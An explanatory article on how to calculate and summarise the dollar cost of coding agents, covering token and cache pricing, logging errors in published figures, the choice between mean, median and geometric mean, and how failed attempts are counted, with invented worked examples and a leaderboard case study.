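# Summarising what coding agents cost: means, medians and comparisons across different task sets

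## What a cost-per-task figure is made of

A coding agent is a program that carries out software work with little or no human help: it reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests, takes in the results and tries again. It has two parts. A language model produces the text and code. The harness, which is the software around the model, supplies its prompts and tools, controls what the model sees at each step and keeps the loop running. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two well-known harnesses. The word "agent" covers the pair, because one and the same model can cost very different amounts in different harnesses. (Some researchers call the harness a scaffold.)

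Researchers compare coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic way of marking them. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, each task is a real issue from a GitHub repository, such as a bug report. The agent gets the repository and the issue and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests, which includes some that the old code failed and some that it passed. An attempt is one run of one agent on one task. Failed attempts cost money too, since the company that serves the model charges for the calls the harness makes.

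Published evaluations have often reported accuracy without cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by reporting dollar cost alongside accuracy for every agent. They ran 21,730 attempts across nine benchmarks, for about $40,000.

A cost-per-task figure comes from a cost table, which has a row for each task and a column for each agent. Each cell holds the cost and outcome of one attempt. The headline cost is the single published number that summarises a column, and the simplest way to calculate it is to divide the column's total cost by the number of tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, rebuilt such tables from the leaderboard's public logs, 58,197 entries in all. On 48 tasks from a cut-down SWE-bench, the top-scoring agent spent $170.78, or $3.56 a task. Another agent scored 14.6 percentage points lower and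 spent $34.16, or $0.71 a task. To check whether this fivefold difference is real, a reader has to start with a single cell.

### How one entry gets its price

Model providers charge by the token. A token is a piece of text, roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The harness sends input tokens to the model, and the model replies with output tokens.

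At every step, the model needs the conversation so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the test output. Coding agents therefore reprocess a growing transcript over and over, as *TurnCost* (2026) points out. Providers make this cheaper by caching the part of the prompt they have already processed and charging less to reread it. Storing text in the cache is called a cache write, for which Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage or twice the input price for an hour. Fetching the stored text on a later call is called a cache read. It costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models and a fortieth on the newest one, based on the prices on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

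So an attempt involves four kinds of token at four prices. Srinivasan and Menzies price each entry like this:

C = (I − R − W)·p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

Here I is the total number of input tokens, including those read from or written to the cache. R is the number read from the cache, W is the number written to it, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of one token of that kind. The bracket at the front is the fresh input, which is I minus the tokens read from or written to the cache.

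This example uses the GPT-6.2 Astra rates on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page and an invented attempt with 1,000,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. Of the input tokens, 900,000 were read from the cache and 50,000 were written to it.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input (I − R − W) | 50,000 | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Cache reads (R) | 900,000 | $0.40 | $0.36 |
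| Cache writes (W), 30-minute storage | 50,000 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| Output (O) | 10,000 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Total | | | $1.66 |

Without the cache, the same attempt would cost $8.40. The proportions are realistic. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran several agents on private coding tasks and found that between 87 and 98 percent of input tokens were cached in every configuration with usable records. Most of the bill therefore depends on how the cached tokens are counted and priced, and the largest errors in published figures come from this step.

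### Why two entries may not be comparable

Srinivasan and Menzies compared the leaderboard's published cost with their own reconstruction for 333 runs, a run being one agent's pass through a whole benchmark. The median ratio was 1.00, so the typical published figure matched the reconstruction. But about one published figure in twenty was too high by a factor of five or more, and the worst was too high by a factor of 11.7. The leaderboard listed that run at $489.29 for 50 tasks, or $9.79 per task, while the cost reconstructed from token logs was $41.76, or $0.84 per task. Another run was listed at $1,789.67, against a reconstructed $180.13. The same agent had run the same benchmark about five hours earlier, with a similar reconstructed cost but a very different published one.

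In both runs, the logged totals are consistent with cached tokens having been counted twice. This mistake is easy to make because providers define "input tokens" differently. Anthropic leaves cached tokens out of its plain input field and tells developers to add three fields together to get total input. OpenAI's Codex SDK already includes cached tokens in the input count it reports, so code that adds them to that count will count them twice.

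Arjmandi made this error and documented it. The logging code applied Anthropic's convention to all three harnesses in the study, although Codex and a harness called deepagents already included cached tokens in their totals. The code did not double-count Codex's cached tokens, but only because it did not recognise the name of Codex's cache field. It did double-count those of deepagents, so an attempt with 1,000 input tokens, 900 of them read from the cache and 50 written to it, was recorded as 1,950. In the invented attempt above, which has the same proportions, the same error would raise fresh input from 50,000 tokens to 1,000,000 and its cost from $0.40 to $8.00, making the entry $9.26 instead of $1.66.

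When a cache read costs a tenth as much as fresh input, billing a cached token at both rates makes it cost eleven times what it should. The two leaderboard errors were close to that factor, but the larger was 11.7, so something else may have contributed to it.

In Arjmandi's study, the mistake and a smaller one in the pricing of cache writes inflated the recorded costs of the affected harness five- to eightfold. Arjmandi had to withdraw the cost comparison in the first version of the paper, where that harness looked 2.6 and 1.8 times as expensive as its rivals on two models. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 and 1.2. The OpenAI account provides decent outside evidence for the correction, as the new totals came within 2 to 4 percent of the money that had left the account. On the Anthropic account, the new totals fell more than a quarter short, probably because 58 attempts cost money but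 left no record of their token use.

Outdated prices are the other big source of error that Srinivasan and Menzies found. After releasing its o3 model, OpenAI cut the price by 80 percent, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Sixteen o3 runs in the leaderboard's archive use the old prices, so each looks five times as expensive as a run that used the same tokens at the new prices. Some runs used the old rates even after the cut.

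The same tokens can also have different prices on the same day. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Batch work is half that price and a faster mode is double, a fourfold range. A harness may also calculate costs from prices that don't apply. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a setup that used Claude Code with other companies' models. Claude Code's built-in cost report used its own price table and showed 3.5 times the true cost.

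The obvious remedy is to reprice everyone's tokens from a single price list, as Srinivasan and Menzies did. The resulting costs are fairer to compare, though they are no longer what anyone paid. They also depend on what the logs recorded. Forty-two of the extracted runs had no recoverable token records, and where a log recorded cache use only for a whole run, Srinivasan and Menzies had to divide it among the tasks in proportion to prompt length. Their costs cover only model tokens, not hosting, outside tools or the code reviewer's time.

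It is harder to decide how a common price sheet should treat the cache. *TurnCost* notes that several studies of systems that switch between models price all input at a flat rate, as if no cache existed. There is a case for taking the cache out of the comparison. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports an adjusted figure instead of the raw bill, because the raw bill depends on the order of the runs and on what was already in the provider's cache. But some harnesses use the cache better than others, and a flat rate hides that difference.

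In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave several agents the same job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. With one model, the job cost an average of $0.08 in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, at list prices. The provider served nearly all of pi's input from its cache and hardly any of Claude Code's. With pi's cache share, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20. The $1.86 is relevant to a team choosing between the two harnesses for that model, but the gap is specific to that combination of model and harness, since Claude Code's caching worked normally on some other models from the same provider.

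Even a correctly priced entry reflects only one run, and the cost of the same task varies between runs. In the same experiments, the Hermes harness completed one task three times, at costs of $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across 25 combinations of harness and model, the most expensive of three identical runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar twofold variation and recommends at least three attempts per task in each setup, because conclusions from single runs kept reversing. An agent that looks 30 percent cheaper in one attempt at one task may not be cheaper.

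### From a table to one number

Suppose the costs have been calculated correctly, with one price sheet, cached tokens counted once and no missing records. The table below gives invented costs, in dollars, for one attempt by each of three agents at each of six tasks.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
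| 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 (failed) | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.00 (failed) | 6.00 (failed) |
| 6 | 9.00 (failed) | 10.00 (failed) | 20.00 (failed) |

A solves five tasks, B three and C four. B costs more than A on every task and solves nothing that A misses, so a buyer seems to have no reason to prefer B to A. A buyer could reasonably choose either A or C. C is the cheapest agent on tasks 1 to 4 but the most expensive on tasks 5 and 6, both of which it fails.

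Summarising each column in one number means choosing which average to use, which attempts to include and which tasks to include. The average matters because the costs are unequal. A's six costs have a mean of $2.65 but a median, the midpoint of the ordered list, of $1.20. The choice of attempts matters because failures cost money too, and A's one failure accounts for $9.00 of the $15.90 it spent. The choice of tasks matters because how C compares with the other agents depends on how many tasks in the benchmark are like task 1 and how many are like task 6, and on whether the other agents attempted the same tasks.

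## Mean, median and geometric mean of unequal costs

If every agent has attempted the same tasks and every attempt counts, whether it succeeded or failed, the only remaining choice is which average to use. The mean, median and geometric mean are all in common use, and whether agent A or agent C in the invented cost table is cheaper depends on which one is used.

Write c₁ to cₙ for one agent's costs on n tasks. The ordinary or arithmetic mean is their sum divided by n:

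M = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

The median, or midpoint of the ordered list, is halfway between the two middle costs when the number of tasks is even. The geometric mean multiplies the costs together and takes the nth root:

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the costs, converted back to dollars. On a logarithmic scale, $0.10 and $0.20 are as far apart as $10 and $20, so doubling one cost raises the geometric mean by the same factor whether that cost is small or large. The method only works when every cost is above zero, because a single free attempt would make the geometric mean zero.

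A's six costs multiply to 1.728, and the sixth root of that is about 1.10. The three averages for each agent, in dollars, are:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.65 | 3.21 | 4.49 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.75 |

C costs 69 percent more than A by the mean, but 71 percent less by the median and 31 percent less by the geometric mean. B costs more than A by all three measures because it costs more on every task. The three averages can rank two agents differently only if each agent is cheaper on some tasks.

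C has four small costs and two large ones, and the large ones move some averages more than others. If task 6 had cost C $2,000 instead of $20, C's median would still be $0.35, but its geometric mean would roughly double to $1.62 and its mean would rise to $334.

### How unequal real costs are

Real costs can be as unequal as the invented ones. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work, and priced the usage at the providers' list rates. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now has figures for a larger set of logs. A session is one continuous stretch of work, a request runs from one message by the user to the agent's final response, and a step is one call to the model. One session (or request, or step) in ten costs more than the 90th percentile, and one in a hundred costs more than the 99th.

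| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $11.80 | $0.79 | $14.30 | $209 |
| Request | $1.10 | $0.34 | $2.69 | $10.30 |
| Step | $0.14 | $0.09 | $0.25 | $0.94 |

The mean session costs fifteen times as much as the median one. The costs are right-skewed, meaning that they have a long tail on the expensive side. In the table, half the sessions cost $0.79 or less, so together they account for at most 3.4 percent of the total. Another 40 percent cost no more than $14.30 each, which leaves at least 48 percent of the total for the most expensive tenth.

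Some of this skew arises because the number of requests per session varies widely. In the original logs, the median was one request and the mean was nine, while 1% of sessions contained 137 or more. A single request is closer to a benchmark task than a session is, and the mean cost per request is about three times the median. The developers were mostly doing research programming, so other teams' costs could be more or less skewed.

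Token use is skewed across benchmark tasks too. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using the OpenHands harness. Average token use per task had a heavy tail, with the highest average about 7 million tokens above the lowest. Token use also varied between attempts by the same agent at the same task. The attempt that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. This variation was largest on the tasks with the highest token use.

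Human estimates of difficulty are a weak guide for benchmark designers who want to predict which tasks will be expensive. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7 percent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

### The case for the mean

Multiplying the mean cost per task by the number of tasks gives the total cost, which isn't generally true of the median or geometric mean. Six times A's mean is $15.90, the amount A spent. Six times C's median is $2.10, but C spent $26.95. In the original TraceLab logs, the median cost of the 4,265 sessions is $0.61. Multiplying that median by the number of sessions gives about $2,600, but the sessions cost about $40,400 in total.

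Health economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because hospital costs are skewed in the same way. Most patients cost a moderate amount, and a few cost a great deal because of complications, repeat operations or long stays. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, argue that the right average depends on what the figure is for. A health planner budgeting for everyone with a condition needs the mean, however skewed the costs are, because the total budget is the mean cost times the number of patients.

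Their main example is a trial of two treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding, endometrial resection (removing the lining of the womb) and hysterectomy (removing the womb).

| | Resection | Hysterectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | £523 | £1,053 | £530 |
| Geometric mean | £683 | £1,100 | £417 |
| Mean | £790 | £1,110 | £320 |

On these figures, a hospital that gave 1,000 patients resections instead of hysterectomies would save £320,000. Multiplying the difference in medians by 1,000 would give £530,000. This is too high because resection costs were more skewed than hysterectomy costs, and the median leaves out most of what the expensive cases add. Agent C is similar in that it is usually cheap and occasionally very expensive.

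Thompson and Barber also criticise the standard advice to pick a statistical test that suits the shape of the data. For skewed data, that often means a test based on ranks or logarithms. Such a test doesn't compare mean costs, so it can give a low p-value even when there is no good evidence that the means differ. In a trial for back pain, an exercise programme cost £360 per patient on average and usual care £508. The 95 percent confidence interval for the saving ran from −£146 to £442, so the trial gave no good evidence that the programme was cheaper on average. A rank-based test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.02, which most readers would take as substantial evidence of a difference.

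*Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* says it is widely accepted that policy makers need the mean cost in the population.

Patients in a trial of this kind are supposed to resemble the patients whom hospitals will treat later, but a coding benchmark's tasks may look nothing like a particular company's work. The benchmark mean therefore predicts a company's bill only if the task mix is similar. This limit is not a reason to prefer the median, which doesn't give the bill even for the benchmark itself.

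Srinivasan and Menzies warn that medians can understate the cost of a full benchmark run when costs are right-skewed. In their simulations, a team buys trial runs of several agents, estimates what each would cost on the whole benchmark, and picks the most accurate agent that seems to fit its budget. A pick is good if the team can actually afford the agent and its accuracy cannot be distinguished in the data from that of the most accurate affordable agent. On SWE-bench, the cheapest strategy for choosing trial runs needed $353.62 to reach a score of 0.80 for good picks when the team estimated costs from means, while the cheapest strategy with medians needed $449.04. On GAIA, a benchmark of general tool-use tasks, $1,171.54 was enough with means, but no strategy reached the target with medians within the range tested.

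The choice does not always matter this much. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a plan for a study with 20,400 agent sessions, estimates the total cost at $1,873 from median costs in a pilot and $1,966 from mean costs, a difference of 5 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from one agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the Pi harness. Its median cost per session was $0.054 and its mean was $0.092, so the estimate for its 2,520 sessions is $136 using the median and $231 using the mean. The pilot ran only three sessions per agent, and given that median and mean, one of this agent's three must have cost at least $0.17. Three sessions are too few to tell whether one that expensive occurs one time in three or one time in a hundred, so the $231 estimate is also unreliable.

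Public leaderboards mostly report means. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page lists the average cost for a set of 34 very long tasks, and Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard for CursorBench, a benchmark built from real sessions in the Cursor editor, also reports average cost. But multiplying a mean by the number of tasks may not give the total cost if it is a mean of means. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, describes averaging the cost of the attempts at each task, then averaging across the tasks in each of three benchmarks, and then averaging the three benchmarks with equal weight. The benchmarks have 132, 66 and 124 tasks, so a task in the smallest one counts twice as much as a task in the largest. Multiplying the result by all 322 tasks therefore won't generally give the cost of running each task once.

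### When one task decides the mean

The main objection to the mean is that a single task can dominate it. Task 6 accounts for 74 percent of what C spent. Without it, A's mean would be $1.38 and C's $1.39, so nearly all of the gap between their means comes from that task.

C's mean also depends on a single attempt at task 6. Bai and colleagues found that twofold differences between attempts are normal, and that costs vary most on expensive tasks, which also influence the mean most. If C's attempt at task 6 had cost $10 instead of $20, its mean would be $2.83, close to A's $2.65.

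*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) summarises coding agents' costs by medians because the costs have a long tail, and *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), a paper about an agent for drug discovery, does the same. The median has another advantage when a study has a cost cap. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues stopped every attempt at 200 turns. Moving that limit would change the cost of the longest attempts and therefore the mean, but it would not change the median as long as fewer than half the attempts reached the limit.

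The median isn't always steadier than the mean, however. Removing task 6 cuts A's median by two thirds, from $1.20 to $0.40, but its mean by only about half. A has no costs between $0.40 and $2.00, and a median that falls in such a gap can move a long way when one task is added or removed.

A rough calculation shows how many tasks a stable mean requires. Suppose the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, which makes the costs "log-normal". A log-normal distribution with the mean and median of TraceLab's requests would have a 90th percentile of $2.42 and a 99th of $12.02. The recorded values are $2.69 and $10.30, so the approximation is decent. For log-normal costs with mean M and median m, the standard deviation is

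M × √((M/m)² − 1)

which for these requests is 3.1 times the mean. Dividing by the square root of the number of tasks gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimated mean. It comes to 44 percent of the mean with 50 tasks and 14 percent with 500. With 50 tasks, the corresponding error is about 27 percent for the median and 22 percent for the geometric mean.

Those errors are smaller, but they are errors in estimating a different quantity, so a precise median doesn't help someone who needs to know the total bill. The calculation probably overstates the errors for benchmarks, because many everyday requests take only a step or two and few benchmarks have tasks that small.

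### Intervals, percentiles and totals

An evaluator can keep the mean and show how unstable it is, usually with a bootstrap interval. To compare A and C, the evaluator draws six tasks at random from the six in the table, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two agents' means on those tasks. Some draws will contain task 6 two or three times, and about a third won't contain it. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. Six tasks give 46,656 possible draws, few enough to calculate them all. The interval runs from C costing $0.61 less per task than A to C costing $5.77 more, and C is cheaper in 18 percent of the draws. So the table doesn't establish that A is cheaper on average for tasks of this kind, although A was cheaper on these six.

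The draws should be of whole tasks rather than single attempts, because three attempts at one hard task give much less information about the range of costs than attempts at three different tasks. *El Agente Fármaco* draws 22 tasks at a time and keeps all three attempts at each. The method works with any average. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues apply it to medians over 100 tasks, and *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) applies it to mean differences over 40 tasks.

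Simpler methods than the bootstrap often give nearly the same interval. In the trial of resection and hysterectomy, with 78 and 70 patients in its two groups, the bootstrap interval for the £320 difference was £192 to £426. An ordinary t test, which assumes bell-shaped data, gave £204 to £437. *Cost-effectiveness of pain management services for chronic low back pain* cites a rule of thumb that the t test is usually safe with more than 150 participants. Many coding benchmarks have fewer than 150 tasks.

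Neither method can account for expensive tasks that are missing from the sample. If one task in a hundred is extremely expensive, a random set of 50 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. The mean will then be too low and the interval probably too narrow. Tasks can also resemble one another. Srinivasan and Menzies caution that issues from the same repository may not be independent, in which case 50 tasks provide less information than 50 independent ones would. Medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, rather than individual patients, have a similar problem. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* warns that skewed costs may cause serious problems when there are few such groups.

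A tail percentile gives information that no average can. A team that lets agents run unattended may care less about the mean than about how often a task will cost over $100. But tail percentiles need a lot of data. In a set of 50 tasks, the 99th percentile is essentially the cost of the most expensive task.

The simplest option is to publish the total with the number of tasks, as in "$26.95 for these six tasks" rather than "$4.49 per task". This carries the same information as the mean but makes the task set harder to forget. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) makes this point about computer speed. If someone says that a computer takes 10 seconds, the obvious question is which programs it ran. People are less likely to ask this about a speed in operations per second, although the answer matters just as much.

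### Why medians do not subtract

When two agents have attempted the same tasks, the difference between their mean costs equals the mean difference in cost per task. C's mean is $1.84 higher than A's, so C cost an average of $1.84 more per task.

Unlike with means, the difference between two agents' medians can differ from the median of their per-task differences. C's median is $0.85 lower than A's. But from task 1 to task 6, C's cost minus A's is −$0.10, −$0.15, −$0.20, −$1.50, +$2.00 and +$11.00, and the median of those differences is about −$0.13. The $0.85 comes from tasks 3 and 4, which are in the middle when each agent's costs are sorted, and task 4 is the one on which C saved the most.

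The difference between two agents' medians can even favour a different agent than the median of their per-task differences. Suppose agent P costs $1, $5 and $8 on three tasks and agent Q costs $2, $6 and $3. Q's median is $3 and P's is $5, so Q looks $2 cheaper. But Q costs $1 more than P on the first two tasks, so the median per-task difference is $1 in P's favour. P's median comes from the second task and Q's from the third, so subtracting the medians compares the costs of different tasks.

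*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues) tests whether deleting old material from an agent's transcript saves money. For each deletion method, it divides the median cost over 100 tasks by the median cost without deletion. In the 42 evaluations where deletion waited until the material was two turns old, with discounted cache reads, deletion never lowered the median cost and raised it significantly in 26. A method that shortened only the longest attempts could still reduce the total bill without changing the median. That may not have happened, because deletion raises costs by making cached text unusable, which should affect long attempts too, but a ratio of medians can't rule it out.

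### Fleming and Wallace against Smith

The geometric mean is the subject of an old dispute in computing. In the 1980s, engineers compared processors by timing them on a set of programs, and often normalised the results by dividing each time by a reference machine's time. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions, and that engineers should use the geometric mean instead.

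Smith reproduces an example from their paper, with three processors and two programs. Both means in the table weight the programs by their share of the workload, 60 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. The unit of time is not specified.

| Processor | Time on first program | Time on second program | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
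| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Fleming and Wallace worried that the arithmetic mean of relative times can change with the choice of reference machine. With X as the reference, Y's times become 0.5 and 2. Their weighted mean is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, so Y seems 10 percent slower than X. With Y as the reference, X's times become 2 and 0.5, with a weighted mean of 1.4, so X seems 40 percent slower than Y, which contradicts the first result. The geometric mean, with the same weights, avoids the contradiction. It gives 0.87 for Y relative to X and 1.15 for X relative to Y, which are reciprocals. The choice of reference machine makes no difference because the geometric mean of the ratios is always the ratio of the geometric means.

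Smith accepts that the geometric mean is consistent but calls it "consistently wrong". Smith holds that the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it takes to do a given amount of work. Y takes the longest of the three on this workload, but the geometric mean ranks it as the fastest. The remedy is to average the times first and normalise afterwards. Y then takes 38/28 = 1.36 times as long as X, and this ratio doesn't depend on the reference machine either.

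In a starker example from Smith, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the first computer takes 1,001 seconds in total and the second takes 110. In the geometric mean, the first computer's 9-second advantage on the short program offsets its 900-second disadvantage on the long one.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Smith says that Fleming and Wallace also recommend the arithmetic mean for raw times. They recommend the geometric mean for results that are already ratios. *how to benchmark 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers, still describes that advice as "rather obvious". Smith replies that nobody who has the raw times needs to average ratios.

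For agents with a complete cost table and a known workload, Smith has the better argument. C cost $1.95 less than A on tasks 1 to 4 but $13.00 more on tasks 5 and 6, so it cost $11.05 more in total. C is 31 percent cheaper by geometric mean, but that figure is of little use to someone paying for all six tasks.

The geometric mean can be useful when the workload is unknown. The dollar amounts in a benchmark depend on how large its designers made the tasks. A team whose tasks are ten times larger can't use those amounts, but it might be able to use a ratio, such as one agent costing about two thirds as much as another. If that ratio is roughly constant across tasks apart from random variation, the geometric mean estimates it well, and geometric means of task-by-task ratios are common in paired comparisons. But C costs half as much as A on the three cheapest tasks and 2.2 times as much on the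 most expensive one, so the 31 percent figure would badly mislead a team with large tasks.

### Which question each average answers

| Question | Figure to use | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|
| What will all these tasks cost together? | Mean or total | A |
| What does a task in the middle of the range cost? | Median | C |
| By what factor do costs typically differ, if every task counts equally? | Geometric mean | C |
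| How expensive can a single task get? | Tail percentile or maximum | A |

Most people who look up a headline cost want to know how large their bill will be, so the mean is the best default. The median is worth reporting too. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability*, a review of health costs, recommends reporting both because planners budget with the mean, while the median describes the typical patient. For agents, a large gap between the two also shows that the bill depends on a few very expensive tasks. C's mean is nearly 13 times its median, compared with 2.2 times for A.

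## Counting the cost of failed attempts

The averages so far cover all of an agent's attempts, successful or not. Many published figures instead leave out the failures or add their cost to the price of the successes. In the invented cost table, which agent looks cheapest depends on how failures are counted.

Cost per attempt is total spending divided by the number of attempts. Solved-only cost is the mean or median cost of the successful attempts alone. Spend per solution is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved.

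| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total spending | $15.90 | $19.25 | $26.95 |
| Mean cost per attempt | $2.65 | $3.21 | $4.49 |
| Solved-only mean | $1.38 | $0.42 | $0.24 |
| Solved-only median | $0.40 | $0.35 | $0.18 |
| Spend per solution | $3.18 | $6.42 | $6.74 |

A is cheaper than B on every task, but B looks cheaper on both solved-only figures because they leave out the $8.00 it spent failing tasks 4 and 5. A solved those tasks, for $2.00 and $4.00. If A had failed them too, its solved-only mean would have dropped from $1.38 to $0.30. An agent's solved-only cost therefore falls when it fails expensive tasks, and each agent's figure covers a different set of tasks. C spent the most of the three but looks the cheapest, because solved-only cost leaves out the $26.00 of its $26.95 that went on failures.

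Cost per attempt includes failed attempts but doesn't account for how many tasks the agent solved. An agent that gave up on every task after spending one cent would have a very low cost per attempt despite solving nothing. Wang (2026), in *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, notes that GPT-4.1 can look cheap because it fails early.

Spend per solution takes account of both problems. With S for the mean cost of a success and F for the mean cost of a failure, it equals

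S + F × (number of failures / number of successes)

The cost per success is $0.42 + $6.00 × 3/3 = $6.42 for B and $1.38 + $9.00 × 1/5 = $3.18 for A. A's successes and failures both cost more on average than B's, but A's cost per success is lower because it had only one failure for five successes, while B had three failures for three successes.

Even this figure depends on what counts as a success. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) divides all output tokens, including those from failed attempts, by the number of attempts that passed every test at some point. An attempt still counts if the agent later broke its working solution, so the result can be lower than if only final answers were counted.

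### How much of the spending goes to failures

*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, examined a coding agent's runs on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The agent failed ten of the tasks, or 17 percent, and those failures accounted for 32 percent of the spending. The average failure therefore cost about 2.4 times as much as the average success.

The solved-only mean understates spend per solution by the share of spending that goes to failures. In this case, someone who budgeted from the successes alone would be 32 percent short. In the invented table, the shortfall is 57 percent for A, 94 percent for B and 96 percent for C.

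The share varies a lot between agents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on 404 bugs, each of which needed changes in several separate places. For three of the agents, the study's input-token counts seem to cover everything they read:

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Input tokens, fixed | Input tokens, not fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 353 | 91,800 | 121,600 | 1.3 |
| Qwen Code | 109 | 1.61 million | 2.32 million | 1.4 |
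| Gemini CLI | 174 | 1.23 million | 6.66 million | 5.4 |

If these per-bug figures are means, failed attempts used about 16 percent of Codex's input tokens, 80 percent of Qwen Code's and 88 percent of Gemini CLI's. The fourth agent, Claude Code, has input counts of only a few hundred tokens, which presumably exclude cached text. Its failures used 1.6 times as many output tokens as its successes.

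Failed attempts are expensive partly because agents fail hard tasks more often, and hard tasks tend to cost more whether or not the agent solves them. But some of the extra money is wasted. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) summarises several studies in which failed attempts cost more than successful ones, and lists repeated views of the same files and retry loops among the sources of the extra token use.

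### FrontierHarness: two cost rankings of the same attempts

FrontierHarness, a leaderboard launched in September 2026, has one ranking that excludes failed attempts and another that includes them. Its publisher, Runta, ran nine harnesses in 12 configurations on software engineering and terminal tasks, all with the model Kimi K3. Each configuration made 30 attempts, all from the same saved machine state. Runta sells infrastructure for running agents and advertises its token efficiency, so it would benefit if readers believed that harness costs vary a lot.

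The table is in order of solved-only median cost. DSH is DeepSeek Harness, which Runta tested in four configurations.

| Configuration | Passes out of 30 | Solved-only median cost | Cost including failures | Median time of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 15 | $0.0615 | $3.24 | 6m 27s |
| Pi | 18 | $0.0709 | $2.43 | 7m 33s |
| Exo Harness | 16 | $0.0748 | $1.05 | 6m 17s |
| DSH Creator | 19 | $0.1194 | $3.28 | 6m 44s |
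| DSH Standard | 18 | $0.1201 | $3.46 | 6m 17s |
| DSH Minimal | 17 | $0.1214 | $4.72 | 5m 41s |
| Codex | 20 | $0.1243 | $3.47 | 6m 43s |
| Oh My Pi | 17 | $0.1354 | $4.75 | 6m 46s |
| DSH PTC | 18 | $0.1370 | $4.58 | 7m 44s |
| Hermes | 15 | $0.1746 | $2.90 | 6m 58s |
| Kimi Code | 17 | $0.1818 | $3.65 | 7m 56s |
| Claude Code | 19 | $0.2880 | $18.34 | 9m 38s |

OpenCode is the cheapest by solved-only median, but falls to fourth once failures count. According to a warning on the site, OpenCode's $0.0615 covers only 15 passes. Hermes, which also passed 15 times, rises from tenth to third. The most expensive configuration costs 4.7 times as much as the cheapest when measured by solved-only median, and 17.5 times as much when failures count.

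The figure that includes failures is not clearly defined, as neither the site nor the launch thread gives a formula. The site labels it "median cost per task". In the launch thread, Dai (2026) gives the same range, $1.05 to $18.34, as "cost per pass", which would normally mean spending per solution.

Codex's $3.47 could be a true median over its 30 attempts, but that would be odd. At least 15 attempts would have to cost that much or more. Only ten attempts failed, so at least five of those 15 would have to be successes, yet half of Codex's successes cost 12 cents or less. A third possibility is that the figure is a mean over all attempts. OpenCode's spending per solution would then be twice the listed figure, $6.49, and it would rank eighth by that measure instead of fourth.

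If "cost per pass" is the right reading, the two rankings differ in more than how they treat failures, because one uses a median and the other a kind of mean. Dai describes a hard task that Pi fixed for $2.50 and Claude Code for $64.36. One success that expensive barely changes a median. But on this reading Claude Code spent about $348 in total, and that success, if it was one of the 30 attempts, accounts for 18 percent of the total. So failures explain only part of the jump from $0.29 to $18.34.

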